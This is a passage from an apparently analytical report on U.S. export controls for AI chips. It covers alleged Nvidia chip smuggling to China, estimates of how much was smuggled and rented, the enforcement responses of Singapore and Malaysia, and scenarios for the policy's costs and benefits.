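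Liaw and Sun have pleaded not guilty, and Chang was not in U.S. custody when they did so, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune (2026) reported that the court moved the trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro. Supermicro (2026) said that it was not a defendant, had put the two employees on leave and had stopped working with the contractor.

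Prosecutors say neither the defendants nor Supermicro ever had a licence to send the servers to China. If so, the scheme broke the licence requirement itself, and stricter conditions on other companies' licences would not have prevented it.

### The missing chips at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out Nvidia chips from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg analysis of customs data reported by the Thai news site Thairath Online. More than half the chips were Blackwells. But when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000 chips.

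The difference of 50,000 chips is suspicious but doesn't prove smuggling. The first number comes from customs records and the second from a count of installed servers, so some of the missing chips could have been in warehouses or on their way to a site. Megaspeed could also have sold some lawfully to another company in the region. Epoch AI allows that possibly none of the missing chips went to China. Still, 50,000 chips would fill more than 6,000 standard servers, which is a lot of equipment to have in storage.

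Rogelberg gives a higher figure, reporting that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. That is more than the value of all its known imports up to November 2025, so the figure must rest on other records or cover a longer period.

Megaspeed bought some of its servers from Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on a U.S. blacklist, but Aivres could still buy Nvidia's products and resell them within the export rules, according to Tom's Hardware's account of a New York Times investigation. Megaspeed also rented chips to Alibaba, which U.S. rules allowed at the time. Megaspeed's Chinese customers could therefore have used many of its chips without any smuggling.

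Megaspeed says that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business". According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia denied that the company had ties to China and has said it found no evidence of diversion. Yet Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce Department investigators asked for its sales records. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) takes these dates from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. The statement did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) notes.

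The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In June 2025 American agents and Singaporean officials jointly inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

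The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List only in November 2026, about two years after it began investigating the company. Private companies also acted on their suspicions. Nvidia banned sales to Megaspeed, and Bridge Data Centres removed it as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Hao Global and the smaller cases

The evidence is firmer for a company called Hao Global, because its case led to a plea deal. Citing that deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, enough to fill 222 standard servers. These chips have more than twice the computing power that a foreign data centre can now provide to Chinese companies without a licence, but they make up only about 0.6 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases.

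Several of the smaller cases come from journalists' interviews with brokers in China. One broker, who called himself William, arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Such accounts are hard to verify because a broker may exaggerate to impress a reporter or a customer.

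New cases have appeared since Epoch AI made its list. *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China* (Popa, 2026) reported in October that the authorities had arrested a California man whom they accuse of using false paperwork to smuggle servers through Malaysia and Singapore. The servers' alleged value of more than $300 million would make this one of the largest cases so far.

### Military-linked buyers

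Most of these cases concern how chips got to China, and the final user often remains unknown. The best direct evidence about sensitive users comes from the buyers' own records. In *Covert Compute*, a study for C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. Most of these buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the country's defence industry.

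The chips were hard to find because buyers had bundled them into contracts worth millions of dollars and bought them through companies without the usual credentials. Kondi counted only chips the documents mentioned explicitly, so the true number is almost certainly higher.

Fifty-six chips are too few to train a large modern model, but they are enough to run one or to do useful research. The purchases show that institutions that would have trouble getting a licence can obtain restricted chips, but not how many chips they have in total. A university with defence ties may do some military research without being on the Entity List.

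*The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, by WireScreen, a company that researches Chinese businesses, names Tsinghua University in Beijing among institutions with close defence ties that have obtained restricted chips. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET's McFaul and Bresnick, uses the Chinese military's procurement documents, which it describes as the military's AI "wish list". These documents are good evidence of what the military wants, but they don't prove that it received the chips it requested.

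Barred users may also rent computing power. Tan, in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), writes that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, though this is again a count of those that tried, whether or not they succeeded.

Kondi also used trade data to trace 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5 per cent of the value of the purchases in the Supermicro indictment. Of the three transit countries, only Malaysia is among the five for which BIS introduced a new licence requirement in November 2026.

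### How Epoch AI gets to 660,000

Most smuggling never becomes public, so any estimate of the total depends on guesses about unreported cases. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent probability that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would provide about a third of all the compute in China at the central estimate, and more than half at the top of the range.

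The estimate combines two counts of smuggled chips, one of chips leaving the legal supply chain (diversion) and one of chips reaching users in China, usually through a dealer (resale). The two totals should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip has to pass through both stages.

The diversion count starts with the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of cases. Epoch AI reduces this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scales it up to include undiscovered schemes. Its central guess is that 25 per cent of smuggling is discovered, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, although a footnote in the same report puts the top of the range at 60 per cent. The resulting diversion count is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

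Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its guess partly on estimates for tax evasion, of which about 25 per cent is detected, and corporate fraud, at 33 per cent. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this choice. If 530,000 is the total and 25 per cent of it has come to light, then about 132,500 H100-equivalents in the known cases really reached China. Keeping that number fixed and changing only the detection rate gives these totals:

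- 10 per cent detected: about 1.3 million;
- 25 per cent detected: 530,000;
- 60 per cent detected: about 220,000;
- 80 per cent detected: about 170,000.

These totals span almost the whole range of the diversion count, so most of its uncertainty comes from this one guess.

A single rate also probably does not fit every scheme. At 25 per cent, about 400,000 H100-equivalents would have reached China through undiscovered schemes, nearly three times the total alleged in the Supermicro case. A few students carrying chips in their luggage can easily escape notice, but a scheme to buy billions of dollars of servers involves manufacturers, banks and freight companies. If large schemes are more likely to come to light, the estimate is probably too high. But investigations are slow. Epoch AI notes that a long time passed between BIS's hold on shipments to Company-1 and the indictment, so other large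 cases may already be under investigation.

For the resale count, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch AI assumes that China had between 38 and 150 dealers that year and that most sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips each. If 75 dealers sold 1,600 chips each, they would have sold 120,000. Epoch AI thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through such dealers, which would bring the total for the year to about 146,000. It repeats the calculation many times with different values to find a plausible range.

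The 2025 figures allow for much larger dealers during the American restriction on the H20. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, including nearly $400 million through one company, Gate of the Era. The resale count is about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Reporters contacted only 25 of the dealers in the first investigation and 11 in the second, which weakens the evidence. A dealer that advertises chips may not have any, and two dealers may be offering the same batch.

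Epoch AI then averages the two counts, giving more weight to the diversion count. The combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is probably too narrow. It is narrower than the range of either count, which would be reasonable if their errors were unrelated, but five cases appear in both, and the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may include some from the alleged Supermicro scheme. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the total is above 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with a diversion count that goes as low as 180,000.

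### Do other estimates confirm it?

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It also estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing power China acquired for training that year, with a median of 10 per cent. The paper describes the result as an extrapolation from known cases.

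*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that smugglers had brought 452,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and added its own simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS, and received feedback from the ChinaTalk analyst and two people who worked on the CNAS estimate. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers or their sales, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

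The estimates can also change quickly. News of the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000, although the case has yet to go to trial.

Much of the remaining difference between the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates comes from their assumptions about which types of chip were smuggled. Epoch AI estimates about 466,000 smuggled chips and ChinaTalk about 378,000, a gap of less than a quarter. In H100-equivalents the gap is nearly half, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the 2025 chips were Blackwells.

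Trade statistics provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, compares Chinese and Malaysian records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap. Selling the chips is legal in China, so importers there have little reason to hide them, but Malaysian exporters have good reason to.

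The missing $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of value to computing power that Epoch AI uses for the Supermicro case. That is substantial for one transit country, though well short of 660,000. Two countries' trade statistics can also differ without any diversion, for example because the countries have different rules for recording goods that pass through a third country.

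RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports a much lower estimate by U.S. officials, that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. People familiar with the matter also doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000. Both assessments predate the Supermicro indictment. If even half of Company-1's purchases went to China, that case alone would account for more than 25,000 chips.

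Smuggled chips may also be less useful than the same number of legally bought chips. Nvidia says it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, and argues that building a data centre with smuggled chips makes little sense. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well such chips work in large clusters, but that engineers outside Nvidia may be able to fix many of the problems.

### Compute that Chinese companies rent

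These estimates cover only chips inside China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents remotely (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than the median of any smuggling estimate. It added up what was known about individual projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and increased the total to allow for unreported ones. The largest source of uncertainty is an Oracle-run cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

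King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because the lower figure covers only rentals that journalists and companies have reported, while the upper figure covers everything available for anyone to rent. King calculated the upper figure by taking the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracting those that Chinese companies, American AI developers and other companies were keeping for themselves. Chinese companies certainly weren't renting all of the remainder, and King thinks the actual number is probably near 670,000.

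King's estimate and ChinaTalk's also overlap, since both rely on press reports about the same group of data centres. No cloud provider has published its own figures. ChinaTalk asked the four main American ones how much of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would answer. BIS apparently didn't know the total either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the agency was still working out how Chinese developers rented chips overseas.

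ByteDance accounts for most of the 13 per cent of China's remote access that the Center for Technology and Statecraft attributed to American data centres in December 2026. According to Rogelberg, the researchers' central estimate is that the company will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top-of-the-range Blackwells there by the end of the year. If each is worth about 2.3 H100s, that is 138,000 H100-equivalents. If that were the whole 13 per cent, China's remote access worldwide would total about 1.06 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's figure. But the researchers' range for ByteDance is 10,000 to 200,000 chips, so the match may be a coincidence.

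Some of ByteDance's American rentals may be unrelated to developing AI models. The company still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's American business, which needs a lot of computing power to recommend videos.

Chinese companies appear able to train large models on rented overseas chips as well as run them. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use overseas compute for large-scale training, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. This is not very convincing, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the same data centre, and a one-second delay in progress reports to the customer matters little.

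Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved a lot of this rented capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. Aolani Cloud's 36,000 B200s for ByteDance would alone add about 82,000 H100-equivalents. Aolani was to buy them from Aivres, which also supplied Megaspeed, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026).

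### The routes compared

The table shows the main ways Chinese users get American computing power. Amounts are in H100-equivalents unless given in chips. For rentals, the table applies the Center for Technology and Statecraft's 13 per cent to ChinaTalk's median.

| Route | Amount | Can licence conditions reach it? | Can the November 2026 rule reach it? | Confidence in the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
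| Chips sold to China before BIS restricted them | About 460,000 (ChinaTalk) | No | No | Fairly high, from sales data |
| H200s sold to China under licence | About 20,000 chips reported delivered; about 880,000 AI chips approved | Yes | Not needed, because these sales already require a licence | High for approvals, moderate for deliveries |
| Smuggling into China | 660,000 by the end of 2025, range 290,000 to 1.6 million (Epoch AI) | Only if a licensed company diverts the chips | Partly, by requiring licences in five countries | Low |
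| Purchases by universities and institutes, mostly with defence ties | At least 56 chips in six months (Kondi) | No, if the seller has no licence | Partly, as for other smuggling | High for the minimum; no estimate of the total |
| Rental outside the United States | About 900,000 | Only if the operator got its chips under licence | Yes, above 12 million TPP | Low |
| Rental in the United States | About 130,000 | No | No | Very low |

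The rows can't simply be added up, because the universities' chips are probably part of the smuggled total and the estimates for different routes cover different periods. A rented chip may also have several customers in one week, some of them outside China.

BIS approved about 880,000 chips for sale to China in roughly six months, nearly twice as many as Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in over two years. If the Chinese government let companies import all of them, licensed chips could quickly become more important than smuggled ones, and licence conditions would apply to a much larger share of the computing power China gets from American chips. Smuggling would still matter for barred users and for Blackwell chips, which are too powerful to qualify for those licences.

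Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow of chips. Konstantin Pilz, who founded the Center for Technology and Statecraft, expects the new licence requirements in Southeast Asia to push smugglers towards Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

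## Host countries, rival suppliers and the costs of control

If smuggling does shift to Japan, Taiwan or Europe, BIS will need help from the governments there, as it already does in Southeast Asia. International law generally forbids a government from enforcing its laws in another country without that country's consent. BIS therefore can't search a data centre in Johor, seize its servers, force its staff to hand over records or arrest its directors.

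A licence condition only partly secures inspectors' access to chips abroad. BIS can require an operator to admit inspectors, and an operator that refuses breaks its licence and may lose access to future chips. But the inspectors still can't go in, and the host government can object even to a visit the operator has accepted.

### What Singapore has done

Singapore has offered to help with American checks but not to enforce American rules itself. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, as saying that Singapore wants "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". Singapore had already helped with the June 2025 inspection of Megaspeed.

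Inspection visits in Singapore are of limited use because most of the chips that Singapore companies buy never enter the country. According to 2025 figures in Tham (2026), *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue was attributed to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. An inspector in Singapore can read the invoices but can't count the chips if a Singapore company orders servers that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia.

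Singapore has also prosecuted people for fraud under its own law. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) describes the case against a man named Li and a company he controlled, Luxuriate Your Life. Police allege that in November 2023 Li falsely told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers it was buying and lease them to others.

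*Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reported in July that prosecutors had charged four companies and authorities had seized assets worth S$56 million. According to preliminary findings, servers from Dell and Super Micro went to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia. In November prosecutors charged a fifth person with 41 offences in a case involving 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). Another defendant, Alan Wei, has pleaded not guilty (Hess, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*, 2026).

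The fraud charges suggest that Singapore can punish some buyers whom no licence condition binds. A buyer there who lies when a supplier asks where the servers will end up may have committed a crime, whether or not the sale needed an American licence. Suppliers therefore have good reason to ask detailed questions and keep the answers. But fraud law doesn't help against an operator that openly rents its chips to a Chinese company, because the operator hasn't deceived anyone.

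Singapore complains that the United States has not helped it enough. The prime minister said that Singapore had asked for information and "not all of it was forthcoming". Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that the Ministry of Home Affairs went further, saying the Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests, especially in the Super Micro case. American prosecutors may have been protecting evidence for their own case. Even so, Singapore can't easily prove that a buyer lied about a server's destination if the evidence of where it went is in the United States.

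### What Malaysia has done

Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips, but it has controlled their export since July 2025. The trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a permit and have to give 30 days' notice, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025). The ministry used the Strategic Trade Act 2010's "catch-all" power over goods that are not on the country's control list.

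The directive differs from the announcement. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the directive's main category of chips mirrors the American one. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* notes that the directive covers such chips whatever their country of origin. But under the procedure the firm describes, exporters must notify officials only if a shipment may involve a "restricted activity", and officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit.

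*Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), the World Trade Organization's entry for Malaysia's notice of the measure, describes the Act as controlling strategic goods and activities that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. If "restricted activity" means only weapons work, a company sending H100s to a Chinese chatbot developer could argue that it didn't have to notify anyone.

The permit also applies only when chips move. Malaysian rules don't require data centres to disclose who uses them, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). An operator that rents 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai developer without a licence can therefore break the November 2026 rule but apparently no Malaysian law.

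Teoh reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to collect some information about customers and to limit their Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer. This limit is far looser than the American rule. If the 49 per cent applied to chips, a partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the number that now triggers the licence requirement.

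Malaysia's enforcement became firmer during November. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later the ministry said it had not cleared the company. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating the company, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The next day a deputy minister announced a review of whether anyone had re-exported chips in breach of Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

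After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia told its data centres not to host them, lease space to them or provide them with services. It is unclear whether this instruction is legally binding. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) says the ministry had the investment agency notify operators, while *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) calls the instruction an order.

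On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of chip importers. He asked how "they expect us to enforce" without knowing who the importers were. BIS may not have a complete list either. Until November most Malaysian buyers needed no licence, so Nvidia and the server makers probably have the best records. BIS will learn the names of future buyers from licence applications and from the reports on exempt American companies, though U.S. confidentiality rules may make it harder to share them with Malaysia.

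Malaysia has also set a limit on its cooperation. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that his government would not accept conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia. A ban on renting chips to one Chinese developer doesn't conflict with that position, but a licensing policy that in practice keeps every Chinese-owned data centre from getting American chips comes much closer to doing so.

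Singapore and Malaysia have given the most detailed public responses of the five countries singled out in November. Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil do not seem to have made comparable commitments by early December.

### The threat to host countries

In the November rule, the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips, and a lower status in the American export control system. It could also act against the foreign companies and people involved.

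Import restrictions may be the most serious of these, because they could affect goods unrelated to AI. Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth RM233 billion, according to The News International, and Anwar has said the country will enforce export laws to protect that trade.

The rule's summary doesn't define tolerating evasion. Malaysia lets operators keep their customers' names private, which could count as tolerating it. But Malaysia also asked for importers' names, and could reasonably object if the United States withheld them and then punished it for failing to act. Vague threats may encourage governments to do more than the minimum, but a government that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to help.

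These governments also have to weigh the cost of helping. Mustaffa reports from official figures that data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion, or 35 per cent, of Malaysia's approved investment in the first nine months of 2026. Over the same period the United States was the largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion across all sectors, but China and Singapore each contributed about RM38 billion.

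Bankers told Teoh on 13 November that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. The government did not announce the rule until three days later, so they were reacting to the Megaspeed scandal and to the controls they expected. One former data centre manager, speaking anonymously, told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". By 6 December Anwar had asked two ministers to assess the effects of the American restrictions, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He called the situation worrying but under control.

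### When an operator would switch to Chinese chips

BIS also relies on operators wanting American chips. An operator that can fill its data centre with Huawei's processors doesn't need an American licence, so licence conditions don't affect it.

A hypothetical Malaysian operator could earn $100 million a year from American chips, half of it from Chinese customers, but can't get a licence to serve them. If it replaces 60 per cent of the lost business, it earns $80 million. Chinese chips would let it keep its Chinese customers. If costs are the same, it gains by switching only if Chinese chips would bring in more than $80 million, or 80 per cent of what American chips would earn without the restriction.

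More generally, if *c* is the share of revenue from Chinese customers and *r* is the share of that revenue the operator can replace, then:

break-even level = 1 − *c* × (1 − *r*)

For an operator with only Chinese customers, the break-even level falls to 60 per cent if the operator can replace 60 per cent of that business, and to zero if it can't replace any. The operators most dependent on China are therefore the most likely to switch, and they are also the operators the November rule most has to influence.

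This calculation depends on the operator's other customers accepting Chinese chips. Many would not, because their programs are written for Nvidia's. BIS has also made switching legally risky. It warned in May 2025 that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors, could violate General Prohibition Ten, because their makers may have broken American export rules to produce them.

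For now, the main obstacle to Chinese AI chip exports is supply. Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2026) argue in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that China can't make enough advanced AI chips for its own companies, let alone for export. Tan also describes a severe short-term shortage of Chinese chips for foreign buyers. Huawei doesn't publish regular figures for its AI chip output or exports, so it is hard to tell how quickly the shortage might ease.

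In May 2025 a national AI programme using Huawei's chips launched in Malaysia, apparently the first to deploy them outside China, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council. Its target was 3,000 advanced processors by 2026. ByteDance's reported project with Aolani Cloud in Malaysia involved twelve times as many chips, Nvidia B200s that are probably much faster than Huawei's.

So far, operators seem to be pulling back more than switching to rival suppliers. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) relay reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. These sales could add to diversion if buyers are hard to check, although sales within the five countries now generally need a licence.

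Nanos and colleagues also cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. If the halt lasts, even operators that follow every rule will get no new chips. They may then have more reason to look for a Chinese supplier than if BIS had imposed strict conditions but kept approving sales.

### Is renting a chip the same as owning it?

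Supporters of controls on rented compute want consistent rules for sales and rentals. Jensen Huang partly agreed in his December testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. According to Rogelberg, he said there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, but he also defended remote access as "a feature of the last policy".

A government can be consistent by allowing both sales and rentals or by restricting both, so consistency doesn't settle the dispute. Sales and rentals are also not quite equivalent, since Tan notes that rented compute is enough to train leading models or analyse intelligence, but that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions can require chips on hand.

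The stronger argument for controls is that Chinese developers would lose computing power they need. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their latest language models on rented chips in Southeast Asia, which is reasonable evidence for this. How much the loss would slow them is uncertain and depends on how quickly they could find chips in China.

Controls on rentals would do less to stop finished Chinese models from spreading. Bresnick points out that at least 16 companies headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The November rule covers compute for Chinese companies, so it generally doesn't prevent an American company from running a published Chinese model for its own customers.

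Supporters also expect controls to help in negotiations. The Trump administration secured continued access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending an expansion of its export controls. Supporters argue that a licence to buy H200s would be worth more to Beijing if Chinese companies couldn't rent advanced chips. But China's cool response to the H200 offer suggests that it already values using its own chips highly.

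### The Commerce Department and Nvidia

The Commerce Department says that computing power based on American technology in foreign data centres should not be used against American security interests. That explains why it restricts foreign rentals, but not why it leaves rentals in the United States open. Rogelberg reports that the department and BIS did not respond to a request for comment on that gap. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was due to appear before the same Senate committee on 17 December.

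Nvidia argues that broad access to American compute keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology, and Huang has argued that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance faster. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument is weaker because China has pursued self-reliance even when the United States was willing to sell. It therefore depends on how much faster China would move under tighter controls, which nobody has measured.

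### What controls might cost

Controls on rentals cost some businesses money, as the stalled deals in Malaysia suggest. The long-term loss is harder to estimate. Rogelberg cites a forecast by SemiAnalysis that overseas leasing by large Chinese cloud companies will double between 2026 and 2029, which gives an idea of the business at stake. But if demand for its chips still exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell them to other buyers. Most of the loss would then fall on operators with half-built data centres in Johor and on their lenders.

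Retaliation is a more serious risk. When the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies in 2025, China responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, though Tan notes that high American tariffs also contributed. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, by Tan's figure, and the American defence industry relies on them.

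The episode is good evidence that China can retaliate effectively, but weaker evidence that it would do so over rentals. Rentals matter to China's largest AI companies, but not to the thousands of subsidiaries that the 2025 rule could have affected. The Straits Times reported that China had warned of retaliation over the November rule.

Opponents also fear losing the intelligence about Chinese developers that American agencies can gather from cloud providers. Tan calls the value of this intelligence an open question, and outsiders can't answer it because any evidence would be secret. This is mainly an argument against restricting American clouds, and it hardly counts against the November rule, which covers only data centres abroad.

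The last objection is about timing. By keeping rentals open, the United States keeps the option of cutting them off suddenly if China's AI becomes more threatening, but Tan warns that it "can pull this lever only once". That is probably too strong, because governments can relax controls and reimpose them, as the 2025 truce shows, and BIS could lower the November threshold later. But the United States can't recover the element of surprise. Chinese companies now know that they may lose access, and can plan for it by buying domestic chips or signing contracts with many small providers.

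### Rhodium Group's scenarios

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, tries to quantify the choice by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies.

In the first scenario, President Trump makes deals with China and steers Chinese renters towards large American cloud companies. In the second, the government enforces the limits on remote access, cracks down on smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be.

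| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Tight controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

These are forecasts, and the results for 2030 depend heavily on how fast Chinese factories increase production. Tight controls raise the American advantage from 5 times to 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly, but only from 3 times to 5 times if it grows quickly.

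Comparing the scenarios this way assumes that American policy doesn't affect Chinese production. Huang argues that it does. Suppose he is right, and Chinese production grows fast under tight controls and slowly if the United States makes deals with China. The American advantage in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy, and the controls have gained nothing by that date. If policy makes little difference to Chinese production, tight controls leave the United States further ahead whether that production grows fast or slowly.

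Even if Huang is right, tight controls would give the United States a much larger lead in 2027. The value of that lead depends on how AI progresses over the next few years. Rhodium describes a camp, including the AI company Anthropic, that expects AI systems to do more of the work of building their successors. If that gives the leader a decisive advantage, a large lead in 2027 could be worth more than the same lead in 2030. Huang's side expects more gradual progress, which would make a temporary lead less valuable. Wessner (2026) takes a middle position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership without investment in innovation at home.

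Rhodium thinks both scenarios require effective action against smuggling and unregulated rentals. Even a government that wants to sell China access to compute needs to close the unofficial routes, because Chinese companies will pay less for official access if they can get compute elsewhere. But Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House keep the United States from committing to either.
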